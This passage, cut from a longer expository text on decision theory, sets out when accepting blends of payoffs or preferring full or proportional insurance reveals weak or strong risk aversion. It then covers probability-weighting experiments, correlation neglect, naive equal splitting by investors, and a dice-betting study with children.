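where E is the expected value. A person with this rule accepts every blend of equally valued independent payoffs. Let P pay −1 or 1 with equal chances. Let R pay −1 with probability ½, and 0.5 or 1.5 with probability ¼ each. R is a mean-preserving spread of P, but P is worth about −0.891 and R about −0.886. The rule has a defect of its own, because raising P's better payment from 1 to 2 lowers P's value to about −0.954.

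Conversely, strong risk aversion ensures that a person accepts blends of independent payoffs with the same distribution. Dekel notes that this holds for any number of such payoffs, so a strongly risk-averse person is happy to spread money equally over all of them. Weak risk aversion is not enough. For the person with the penalty Var·|2 − Var|, X is worth 1, but an equal blend of two independent copies of X has a variance of 1 and is worth 0.

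Even a strongly risk-averse person can refuse to blend equally valued independent payoffs if their distributions differ. The sure 1 and the even chance of 1 or 3 are an example, since a sure amount is independent of every payoff.

### What indifference reveals

Every result about accepting blends has a counterpart for refusing them. A person who refuses, or is indifferent to, every blend of two counter-monotonic payoffs with the same distribution likes each payoff at least as much as its mean. This result also requires continuity in the other direction, so that a limit of payoffs no better than X is no better than X.

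Together, the two results imply that a person who is indifferent to all these blends is risk neutral, because every payoff in the chain from X to its mean is then exactly as good as the one before. He and colleagues show that indifference to blends of exchangeable payoffs, or of any payoffs with the same distribution, is also equivalent to risk neutrality. The same is true of indifference to blends of independent payoffs under the stronger continuity assumption, if a larger sure amount is never worse than a smaller one.

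Risk neutrality here means only that a payoff and its mean are equally good. A person who ranks payoffs by the square of their mean is therefore risk neutral, but values a sure gain of 100 and a sure loss of 100 equally and finds half of each, which is 0, worse than both. This cannot happen if a larger sure amount is never worse than a smaller one. A risk-neutral person then values any blend of equally valued payoffs the same as each of those payoffs.

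A related condition does not require equally valued payoffs. Wang and Wu (2020) prove in *Dependence and Risk Attitudes* that a person is risk neutral if they never care how the risky parts that add up to their total payoff move together. For example, given two bets on the same coin toss that each pay 100, such a person is indifferent between placing both on one side, for a total of 200 or nothing, and placing one on each side, for a certain total of 100. Wang and Wu also prove that, under a continuity assumption, a person who dislikes parts that move together as closely as possible is strongly risk averse.

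### Adding an insurance contract

People more often reveal their attitude to dependence by buying insurance than by blending payoffs. *Risk Aversion and Insurance Propensity* (Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a grape grower whose revenue is 0 if there is heavy rain and 1 otherwise. One contract pays 1 if there is heavy rain, and another pays 1 if there is a drought. If the two events are equally likely, the contracts' payoffs have the same distribution. With the rain contract, the grower has 1 whatever the weather. With the drought contract, the grower has 0 after heavy rain, 2 in a drought and 1 otherwise.

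The rain contract is full insurance, because it removes all uncertainty. Maccheroni and colleagues prove that a person is weakly risk averse exactly when, for every risk, they like full insurance at least as much as any other contract with the same distribution. The proof assumes only that the preference is transitive and depends on nothing but amounts and probabilities. The condition does not involve expected values, and the premium does not have to be fair, since both contracts cost the same.

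The earlier example of a payoff of 3 with probability one third shows why this is enough. Suppose an investor holds an asset that will be worth 2, 1 or 0 in three equally likely states and can choose between two contracts.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Full insurance | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Asset with full insurance | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Other contract | 1 | −1 | 0 |
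| Asset with other contract | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Both contracts pay −1, 0 or 1 with equal chances. An investor who prefers full insurance chooses 1 for certain over a bet with a mean of 1 that pays 3 in one state out of three and nothing in the others. Maccheroni and colleagues show that an experimenter can build such a choice for any payoff. With equally likely states, the asset's value in each state is the running total, up to that state, of the payoff minus its mean. For this bet the differences are 2, −1 and −1, so the running totals are 2, 1 and 0.

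Proportional insurance repays a fixed share of every loss, as many health policies do. A person with continuous preferences is strongly risk averse exactly when they like proportional insurance at least as much as any other contract with the same distribution. The same is true of deductible-limit insurance, which repays the part of a loss above a deductible, up to a limit, as many property policies do.

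The type of contract matters, though. According to *Risk-insurance parity* (2025), a preference for contracts with only a deductible is not equivalent to either weak or strong risk aversion, and neither is a preference for contracts with only a limit. A person's insurance purchases may therefore be weaker evidence of their risk aversion than they seem.

### Payoffs without a limit or a mean

The halving proof works only for payoffs with a finite range, since half of an infinite range is still infinite. He and colleagues extend their results to unbounded payoffs with a finite mean, using a continuity assumption based on the average gap between two payoffs. They show that repeated counter-monotonic blends are no more spread out than averages of independent copies, which approach the mean, so the blends do too.

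If the mean is infinite, weak risk aversion is undefined, and refusing to diversify is not evidence of a taste for risk. Suppose two independent losses each exceed any amount x above 1 with probability 1/√x, as in the earlier example from Assa and Zimper. Each exceeds 100 with probability 10 percent. A blend of half of each exceeds 100 with probability of about 14 percent, and is also more likely than a single loss to exceed any other amount above 1. Anyone who prefers smaller losses therefore refuses to diversify, whatever their attitude to risk. *Risk sharing for background risk models with infinite mean* (2026) proves similar results for some losses that tend to be large together.

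### From choices to conclusions

The table assumes known probabilities, payoffs with finite means, and a preference that is transitive and continuous. The rows for independent payoffs and for blends with a certain payoff require the stronger form of continuity.

| What the person does | What follows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts every blend of two counter-monotonic payoffs with the same distribution | Weak risk aversion | Strong risk aversion |
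| Accepts every blend of two independent payoffs with the same distribution | Weak risk aversion | Strong risk aversion |
| Accepts every certain blend of any number of equally valued payoffs | Weak risk aversion | Strong risk aversion |
| Always likes full insurance at least as much as other contracts with the same distribution | Weak risk aversion | Strong risk aversion |
| Accepts every blend of two exchangeable payoffs | Strong risk aversion | Whether the person accepts blends of equally valued payoffs with different distributions |
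| Always likes proportional insurance at least as much as other contracts with the same distribution | Strong risk aversion | The same |
| Accepts every blend of equally valued comonotonic payoffs | Nothing about risk aversion | Weak and strong risk aversion |
| Is indifferent to every blend of two counter-monotonic payoffs with the same distribution | Risk neutrality | Whether more money is always better |
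| Refuses one blend of two payoffs with the same distribution | The person is not strongly risk averse | Weak risk aversion |
| Refuses one blend of two equally valued payoffs with different distributions | The person has no general preference for diversification | Weak and strong risk aversion |

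## Testing the preference on real choices

An experimenter can test whether a person accepts counter-monotonic blends using an urn of twenty numbered balls and a prize of $100. The participant draws one ball. Three pairs of bets cover small chances, even chances and near-certainty.

| Pair | X pays $100 on | Y pays $100 on | Half of each pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small chance | Ball 1 | Ball 2 | $50 on balls 1 and 2, otherwise nothing |
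| Even chance | Balls 1–10 | Balls 11–20 | $50 on every ball |
| Near-certainty | Every ball except 1 | Every ball except 2 | $50 on balls 1 and 2, otherwise $100 |

The two bets in each pair have the same chances, so nobody has to search for a point of indifference. But some people have lucky numbers and may prefer one bet to the other. To check for this, the experimenter can offer X against Y plus $1, and Y against X plus $1. Anyone who values the bets equally takes the extra dollar both times.

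### Running the test

A sheet with one column per ball should show what the participant receives from X, from Y and from the blend. Without the row for the blend, some participants will take "half of each" to mean a coin toss between the bets. In the small-chance pair, the toss gives a 5 percent chance of $100, while the blend gives a 10 percent chance of $50. Asking participants "What do you get if ball 2 comes up?" catches most misunderstandings.

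The experimenter should also vary the dependence between the bets while keeping each bet's chance of winning the same. Suppose X pays on balls 1–10, and Y pays on balls 11–20, 6–15 or 1–10. These pairs match the earlier counter-monotonic, independent and comonotonic bets on two coin tosses, and a strongly risk-averse person ranks their blends in that order, best first. Someone who splits everything equally out of habit ignores the order.

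People make mistakes, so one refusal proves little. A participant who likes every blend but gives the wrong answer one time in ten has a 65 percent chance of refusing at least one blend in ten questions. If the experimenter asks each question three times and counts only a triple refusal, the chance of a false alarm per question is one in a thousand. The experimenter can estimate how often the participant makes mistakes by including a few questions in which one option pays more on every ball. Indifferent participants may also choose the single bet, so the experimenter can add $1 to the blend on every ball. Anyone who still takes the single bet strictly prefers it to the original blend.

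It is best to pay participants for only one decision, drawn at random, as Weber, Laudenbach and Ungeheuer (2019) did in the laboratory experiments in *How to Alleviate Correlation Neglect*. If every decision is paid, a participant who takes X in one question and Y in another already holds the hedge. Many people wouldn't notice, because they judge each choice on its own, which economists call narrow bracketing. According to *A Theory of Choice Bracketing under Risk* (2021), many applications confuse this habit with correlation neglect, which means treating related risks as if they were independent.

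Curved utility is harder to remove. Someone with concave utility values $50 at least half as much as $100, which favours the blend in all three pairs. Concave utility can therefore explain why someone accepts the blend, but not why they refuse it.

### Small chances and near-certainty

Anyone with linear utility and pseudo-convex weights accepts all three blends. Measured weights predict that a typical person refuses one of them.

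Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, offered participants choices between gambles and cash. The median participant valued a 5 percent chance of $100 at $14 and a 95 percent chance at $78. With linear utility, these answers imply weights of 0.14 and 0.78. The curve that Tversky and Kahneman fitted for gains is

g(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1−p)^γ)^(1/γ), with γ = 0.61.

The weighting function gives weights of about 0.132, 0.186, 0.421, 0.712 and 0.793 to chances of 5, 10, 50, 90 and 95 percent. In the small-chance pair, each bet is worth $13.20. The blend pays $50 with probability 10 percent, so it is worth 50·0.186 = $9.30. In the near-certainty pair, the blend pays a certain $50 plus another $50 with probability 90 percent, so it is worth 50 + 50·0.712 = $85.60.

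| Pair | Value of each bet | Value of the blend | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small chance | $13.20 | $9.30 | A single bet |
| Even chance | $42.10 | $50.00 | The blend |
| Near-certainty | $79.30 | $85.60 | The blend |

A person with this curve also refuses to combine two equal bets on disjoint events when the chances are much larger, such as 25 or 45 percent each. The person prefers the combination only when each chance exceeds about 48 percent, so that one of the bets is almost sure to win. An experimenter who used only coin tosses would never see this refusal. It follows from the results of He and colleagues that a person who refuses is not strongly risk averse.

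The inequality for high chances always holds with this curve. It requires the step up to certainty to add at least as much weight as any other step of the same size. The curve is steep near 0 and near 1 and flatter between them, so a step of any given size adds the most weight at one end of the scale. The step up to certainty adds more than the step up from zero. For a step of 5 percentage points, the weights added are 1 − 0.793 = 0.207 and 0.132.

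Curved utility can hide the failure at small chances. For a person with this weighting curve and square-root utility, the small-chance bet and the blend are worth almost the same, about $1.73 in cash. With slightly more curvature, the person would accept the blend, although the weights would still violate the inequality.

### Questions that don't depend on utility

Tversky and Wakker (1995), in *Risk Attitudes and Decision Weights*, studied weights with two regularities. An event matters more when it turns an impossible gain into a possible one, or a possible gain into a certain one, than when it only makes a gain more likely. For disjoint events A and B, the regularity near impossibility is

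W(A∪B) ≤ W(A) + W(B),

unless A∪B is nearly certain. Pseudo-convexity requires the opposite inequality, so the two are compatible only if the weights add up exactly. The regularity near certainty is

W(A∪B) − W(A) ≤ 1 − W(not B),

unless A is nearly impossible. This is the other half of pseudo-convexity, apart from the exemption, and Tversky and Wakker note that most weighting functions in the literature don't need the exemption.

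They also found a way to test each regularity whatever the person's utility function is. Suppose a person is indifferent between an 11 percent chance of $1 million and an 8 percent chance of $5 million. The experimenter then offers a choice between $1 million for certain and a gamble that pays $5 million with probability 8 percent, $1 million with probability 89 percent and otherwise nothing. Let g be the weighting function and u the utility function, with u(0) = 0. The indifference means that g(0.08)·u(5) = g(0.11)·u(1), with amounts in millions. The gamble pays at least $1 million with probability 97 percent, so it is worth

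g(0.97)·u(1) + g(0.08)·[u(5) − u(1)] = [g(0.97) + g(0.11) − g(0.08)]·u(1).

Ignoring ties, the person therefore takes the certain million exactly when g(0.97) + g(0.11) ≤ 1 + g(0.08). This is the inequality for high chances, and it no longer involves utility.

The corresponding question for small chances uses prizes of $40 and $100. Suppose a person is indifferent between $40 for certain and a gamble that pays $100 with probability 50 percent, $40 with probability 5 percent and otherwise nothing. The person then chooses between a gamble that pays $100 with probability 5 percent and otherwise $40, and a 55 percent chance of $100. By the same algebra, a strict preference for the gamble that guarantees at least $40 means that g(0.05) + g(0.50) > g(0.55), which violates superadditivity. Both questions again require the experimenter to find a point of indifference.

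### What the measured weights show

Tversky and Wakker report the choices of 113 stock brokers between bets on the Fahrenheit temperature in New York at 4 pm on April 1, 1991. The percentages are the shares of brokers who chose each bet.

| | Larger prize | Smaller prize |
|---|---|---|
| Choice 1 | $5,000 if below 60 (65%) | $2,000 if 70 or above (35%) |
| Choice 2 | $5,000 if above 80 (58%) | $2,000 if below 70 (42%) |
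| Choice 3 | $5,000 if below 60 or above 80 (32%) | $2,000 at any temperature (68%) |

Each bet in choice 3 is the sum of the two counter-monotonic bets above it. An expected utility maximizer who takes the larger prize in choices 1 and 2 must also take it in choice 3. But the most common pattern, chosen by 31 percent of the brokers, was to take the larger prize in choices 1 and 2 and the certain $2,000 in choice 3. When the bets involved losses instead of gains, the majority choices reversed.

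The brokers' weights evidently aren't additive, but these answers can't show which half of pseudo-convexity fails. Suppose a broker with linear utility gives a weight of 0.17 to each extreme of temperature, 0.38 to both extremes together, and 0.40 to each of "70 or above" and "below 70". The larger prize is then worth $850 against $800 in choices 1 and 2, and $1,900 against $2,000 in choice 3. This broker answers like the majority, yet 0.38 is more than 0.17 + 0.17, and 0.40 + 0.40 is less than 1, as pseudo-convexity requires.

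Measuring the two halves separately is more informative. Amos Tversky and Craig Fox estimated weights for bets on drawing a ball from an urn with known contents, and for bets on sports results, share prices and the weather. For many pairs of disjoint events, they calculated how far each inequality was from equality. Tversky and Wakker report the medians across participants in three studies. A range means more than one study covered the source.

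| Source of uncertainty | Average of W(A) + W(B) − W(A∪B) | Average of 1 − W(not B) − W(A∪B) + W(A) |
|---|---|---|
| Known chances | 0.05 to 0.11 | 0.10 to 0.19 |
| Basketball playoff game | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Super Bowl | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Dow Jones index | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| San Francisco temperature | 0.20 to 0.27 | 0.23 to 0.26 |
| Beijing temperature | 0.28 | 0.32 |

Under pseudo-convexity, no entry could be positive in the left column or negative in the right column. Every entry is significantly above zero, so for every source the left-column half of the condition fails and the right-column half holds on average. For a prize of $100 and linear utility, two bets on separate ranges of the temperature in Beijing are typically worth $28 less combined than separately. With known chances, the difference is only $5 to $11. Few people seem to have weights that satisfy both halves. Tversky and Wakker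 mention one 1992 experiment in which only 5 of 114 participants had estimates that conflicted with the two regularities.

They also describe a case in which the failure should disappear. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls numbered 1 to 100, each red or green in an unknown proportion. The chance of "even" is known, but the chances of "even and red" and "even and green" are not. "Even" may then have more weight than the sum of the weights of its two parts, as with black and yellow in Ellsberg's urn. Pseudo-convexity therefore fits best when hedging replaces unknown chances with known ones, and worst when it joins small chances of the same kind.

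Fox, Rogers and Tversky (1996), in *Options Traders Exhibit Subadditive Decision Weights*, asked professional options traders to price both kinds of bet. The traders priced bets with known chances at their expected value, so their weights equalled the probabilities and passed both halves with equality. But when payoffs depended on future share prices, an event again affected the price more if it made a gain possible or certain than if it only made it more likely. Fox and colleagues attribute this to the traders' subadditive judgments of probability. Suppose a trader thinks a share has a 30 percent chance of ending between 50 and 55, a 30 percent chance of ending between 55 and 60, and a 50 percent chance of ending anywhere from 50 to 60. A $100 bet on either narrow range is worth $30, but a blend of half of each pays $50 if the share ends anywhere from 50 to 60, and is worth only $25. This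 trader refuses the blend because of inconsistent beliefs, and may have no objection to hedging.

### Do people notice dependence?

Most experiments on diversification ask participants to divide a sum between two assets rather than offering them a ready-made mix, so participants have to work out how the assets combine. According to Weber and colleagues, the first such experiment on correlation, by Yoram Kroll, Haim Levy and Amnon Rapoport in 1988, varied the correlation between assets from −0.8 to 0.8 and found no effect on what people bought.

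Eyster and Weizsäcker (2016), in *Correlation Neglect in Portfolio Choice*, compared pairs of problems that made the same overall returns attainable but had different correlations. For example, one menu might offer the heads bet and the tails bet, and the other the heads bet and a certain 50. A risk-averse investor can get 50 for certain from either menu, by splitting the money equally in the first and ignoring the heads bet in the second. Somebody who always splits equally gets 50 for certain from the first menu, but 75 on heads and 25 on tails from the second. The participants behaved very differently within pairs, and the results fitted a mixture of correlation neglect and equal splitting, neither of which is a preference for diversification.

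More recent work suggests that neglect depends on how people learn about the assets. Weber and colleagues gave 286 people, mostly students, 10,000 euros to divide between two assets. Asset 2's returns had the same distribution as asset 1's, but shifted down by one percentage point, so the only good reason to buy it was to reduce risk. Some participants saw a table of joint outcomes with their frequencies. Others drew 60 pairs of returns, shown as numbers or as bars.

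| How participants learned the returns | Change in the share of asset 2 when the correlation fell from 0.6 to −0.6 |
|---|---|
| Table of joint outcomes | −2.1 points (not significant) |
| 60 draws, as numbers | +7.4 points |
| 60 draws, as bars | +10.6 points |

Most participants with the table had not seen how the assets moved. When the correlation was 0.6, only 21 of 98 said that the assets moved together, compared with 68 of 96 who had drawn numbers. Their neglect therefore came from a failure of understanding and is little evidence of what they wanted. Sampling also worked with real investors in a field experiment, although with a more complicated distribution only the bars had a significant effect.

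This result complicates the advice to show payoffs state by state. Weber and colleagues' table listed the returns of the two assets but not those of a combination, so adding a row for the combination should remove much of the difficulty. An experimenter can also let participants draw balls before they choose, but sampling may change the weights. *The Perception of Dependence, Investment Decisions, and Stock Prices* (Ungeheuer and Weber, 2017) reports that, in earlier experiments, people who learned chances by drawing outcomes overweighted rare events less, or even underweighted them. The refusal in the small-chance pair comes from overweighting, so it could disappear when participants sample. Running the test with and without sampling would show whether it does.

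Ungeheuer and Weber (2021) used a similar task with two stocks. In one experiment, 127 participants saw 100 years of returns at each of three correlations.

| Correlation | Years in which the stocks moved the same way | Average amount in stock 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 20% | 4,112 euros |
| 0.2 | 60% | 3,893 euros |
| 0.6 | 80% | 3,186 euros |

A habit of splitting money roughly equally could explain the amounts on their own, but not why participants held 926 euros more of stock 2 at −0.6 than at 0.6, because such a habit would push all three amounts towards 5,000 euros. That difference is good evidence of a wish to reduce risk, but it doesn't test pseudo-convexity, because the stocks were not equally valued and were never perfect hedges.

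Another of their experiments tested how participants judged dependence when the correlation was always zero. In one version, the stocks moved together in ordinary years and in opposite directions in rare extreme years, and in the other version this was reversed. Of the 94 participants, 78 did not understand the extreme years, and on average they raised their holding of stock 2 from 3,619 to 4,179 euros when the ordinary years offset each other. The 16 who did understand them cut it from 3,531 to 3,018 euros, though this group is too small to establish much. Ungeheuer and Weber conclude that people judge dependence by counting how often two stocks move together. So participants did want to diversify, but they used a rule of thumb to judge what counted as diversification. Two assets that usually offset each other but crash together would look like a good hedge to most of them.

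Correlation neglect may do less harm outside the laboratory, where investors must estimate correlations from past data. Chen (2025), in *Is Correlation Neglect Bad for Portfolio Diversification*, finds that completely ignoring correlations and completely relying on them are both suboptimal. The difficulty of estimating correlations doesn't justify neglecting them in an urn experiment, where participants can see exactly which balls pay.

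### Splitting equally by habit

Equal splitting is the rule of thumb that most resembles a preference for diversification. *Naive Diversification Preferences and their Representation* proves that a preference for more equal shares is equivalent to a preference for diversification plus indifference about which asset gets which share. If two payoffs are exchangeable, a person who cares only about amounts and their probabilities always has that indifference. Equal splitting and a preference for diversification therefore lead to the same blend in the symmetric pairs from the urn.

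Adding a bet on a second toss to the heads and tails bets separates them. Someone who wants as little risk as possible puts nothing on the second toss, while someone who follows the rule puts a third of the money on each bet.

Several studies point to the habit. *Naive Diversification Preferences and their Representation* reviews work from 2001 in which Shlomo Benartzi and Richard Thaler found that some people spread their retirement contributions evenly over whatever funds the plan offered. Guido Baltussen and Thierry Post found in 2011 that participants discarded the assets that looked unattractive on their own and split the money equally among the rest, even when another allocation gave a better chance of reaching every level of return. Anyone who prefers more money would prefer that other allocation, whatever their attitude to risk.

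The largest body of evidence comes from real trades. Gathergood, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2023), in *Naïve Buying Diversification and Narrow Framing by Individual Investors*, studied 118,169 accounts at a British broker between 2012 and 2016. Days on which an investor bought two or more stocks accounted for 30.8 percent of the money invested. On those days, investors often divided the money equally among the purchases, but they rarely tried to balance their whole portfolios. For example, someone who holds 9,000 pounds of one stock and splits another 1,000 pounds equally between that stock and a new one still has 95 percent of the money in the first.

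Gathergood and colleagues also tested why investors split their purchases equally. If investors wanted to spread risk, equal splits should be more common when the stocks are dissimilar. If they were just picking several stocks they liked, equal splits should be more common when the stocks are about equally attractive, for example because they have had similar news coverage or recent returns. The data favoured the second explanation. Equal splits were also no less common when the stocks' own risks were high. A researcher who saw only the day's purchases could easily mistake this rule of thumb for diversification.

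### Children betting on dice

Dieffenbacher's *If children held the purse strings* describes an experiment by the economist Ola Mahmoud with 76 schoolchildren aged 6 to 12. The children were told how many faces of a die were red and how many were blue, then bet on the colour it would show to win coupons for gummy bears. Mahmoud had expected them to bet on a colour even if it was on only one or two faces. Instead, they split their bets equally only when that was optimal, as with three faces of each colour. This suggests that equal splitting is not simply a reflex, since children might be expected to show such a reflex most clearly.

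With three faces of each colour, bets on red and blue are like the heads and tails bets, and splitting the stake equally guarantees half the prize without lowering the average winnings. With five red faces, betting everything on red wins five times out of six, while an equal split still returns only half the prize. The children's choices are therefore evidence against a mechanical rule. But a child who doesn't care about risk loses nothing on average by splitting on the balanced die, so these choices alone are weak evidence of a preference for diversification. The evidence would be stronger if children gave up a gummy bear to split their stake.

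Mahmoud and Degiorgi conclude in *How Elementary is Diversification* that children prefer to diversify, both for variety among goods and to reduce risk among gambles. Choosing different sweets for variety is a separate taste that doesn't require uncertainty. In the clearest case of hedging in Dieffenbacher's account, two of the older boys agreed, on their own initiative, to pool their winnings and divide them equally, which gave each of them half of both payoffs.
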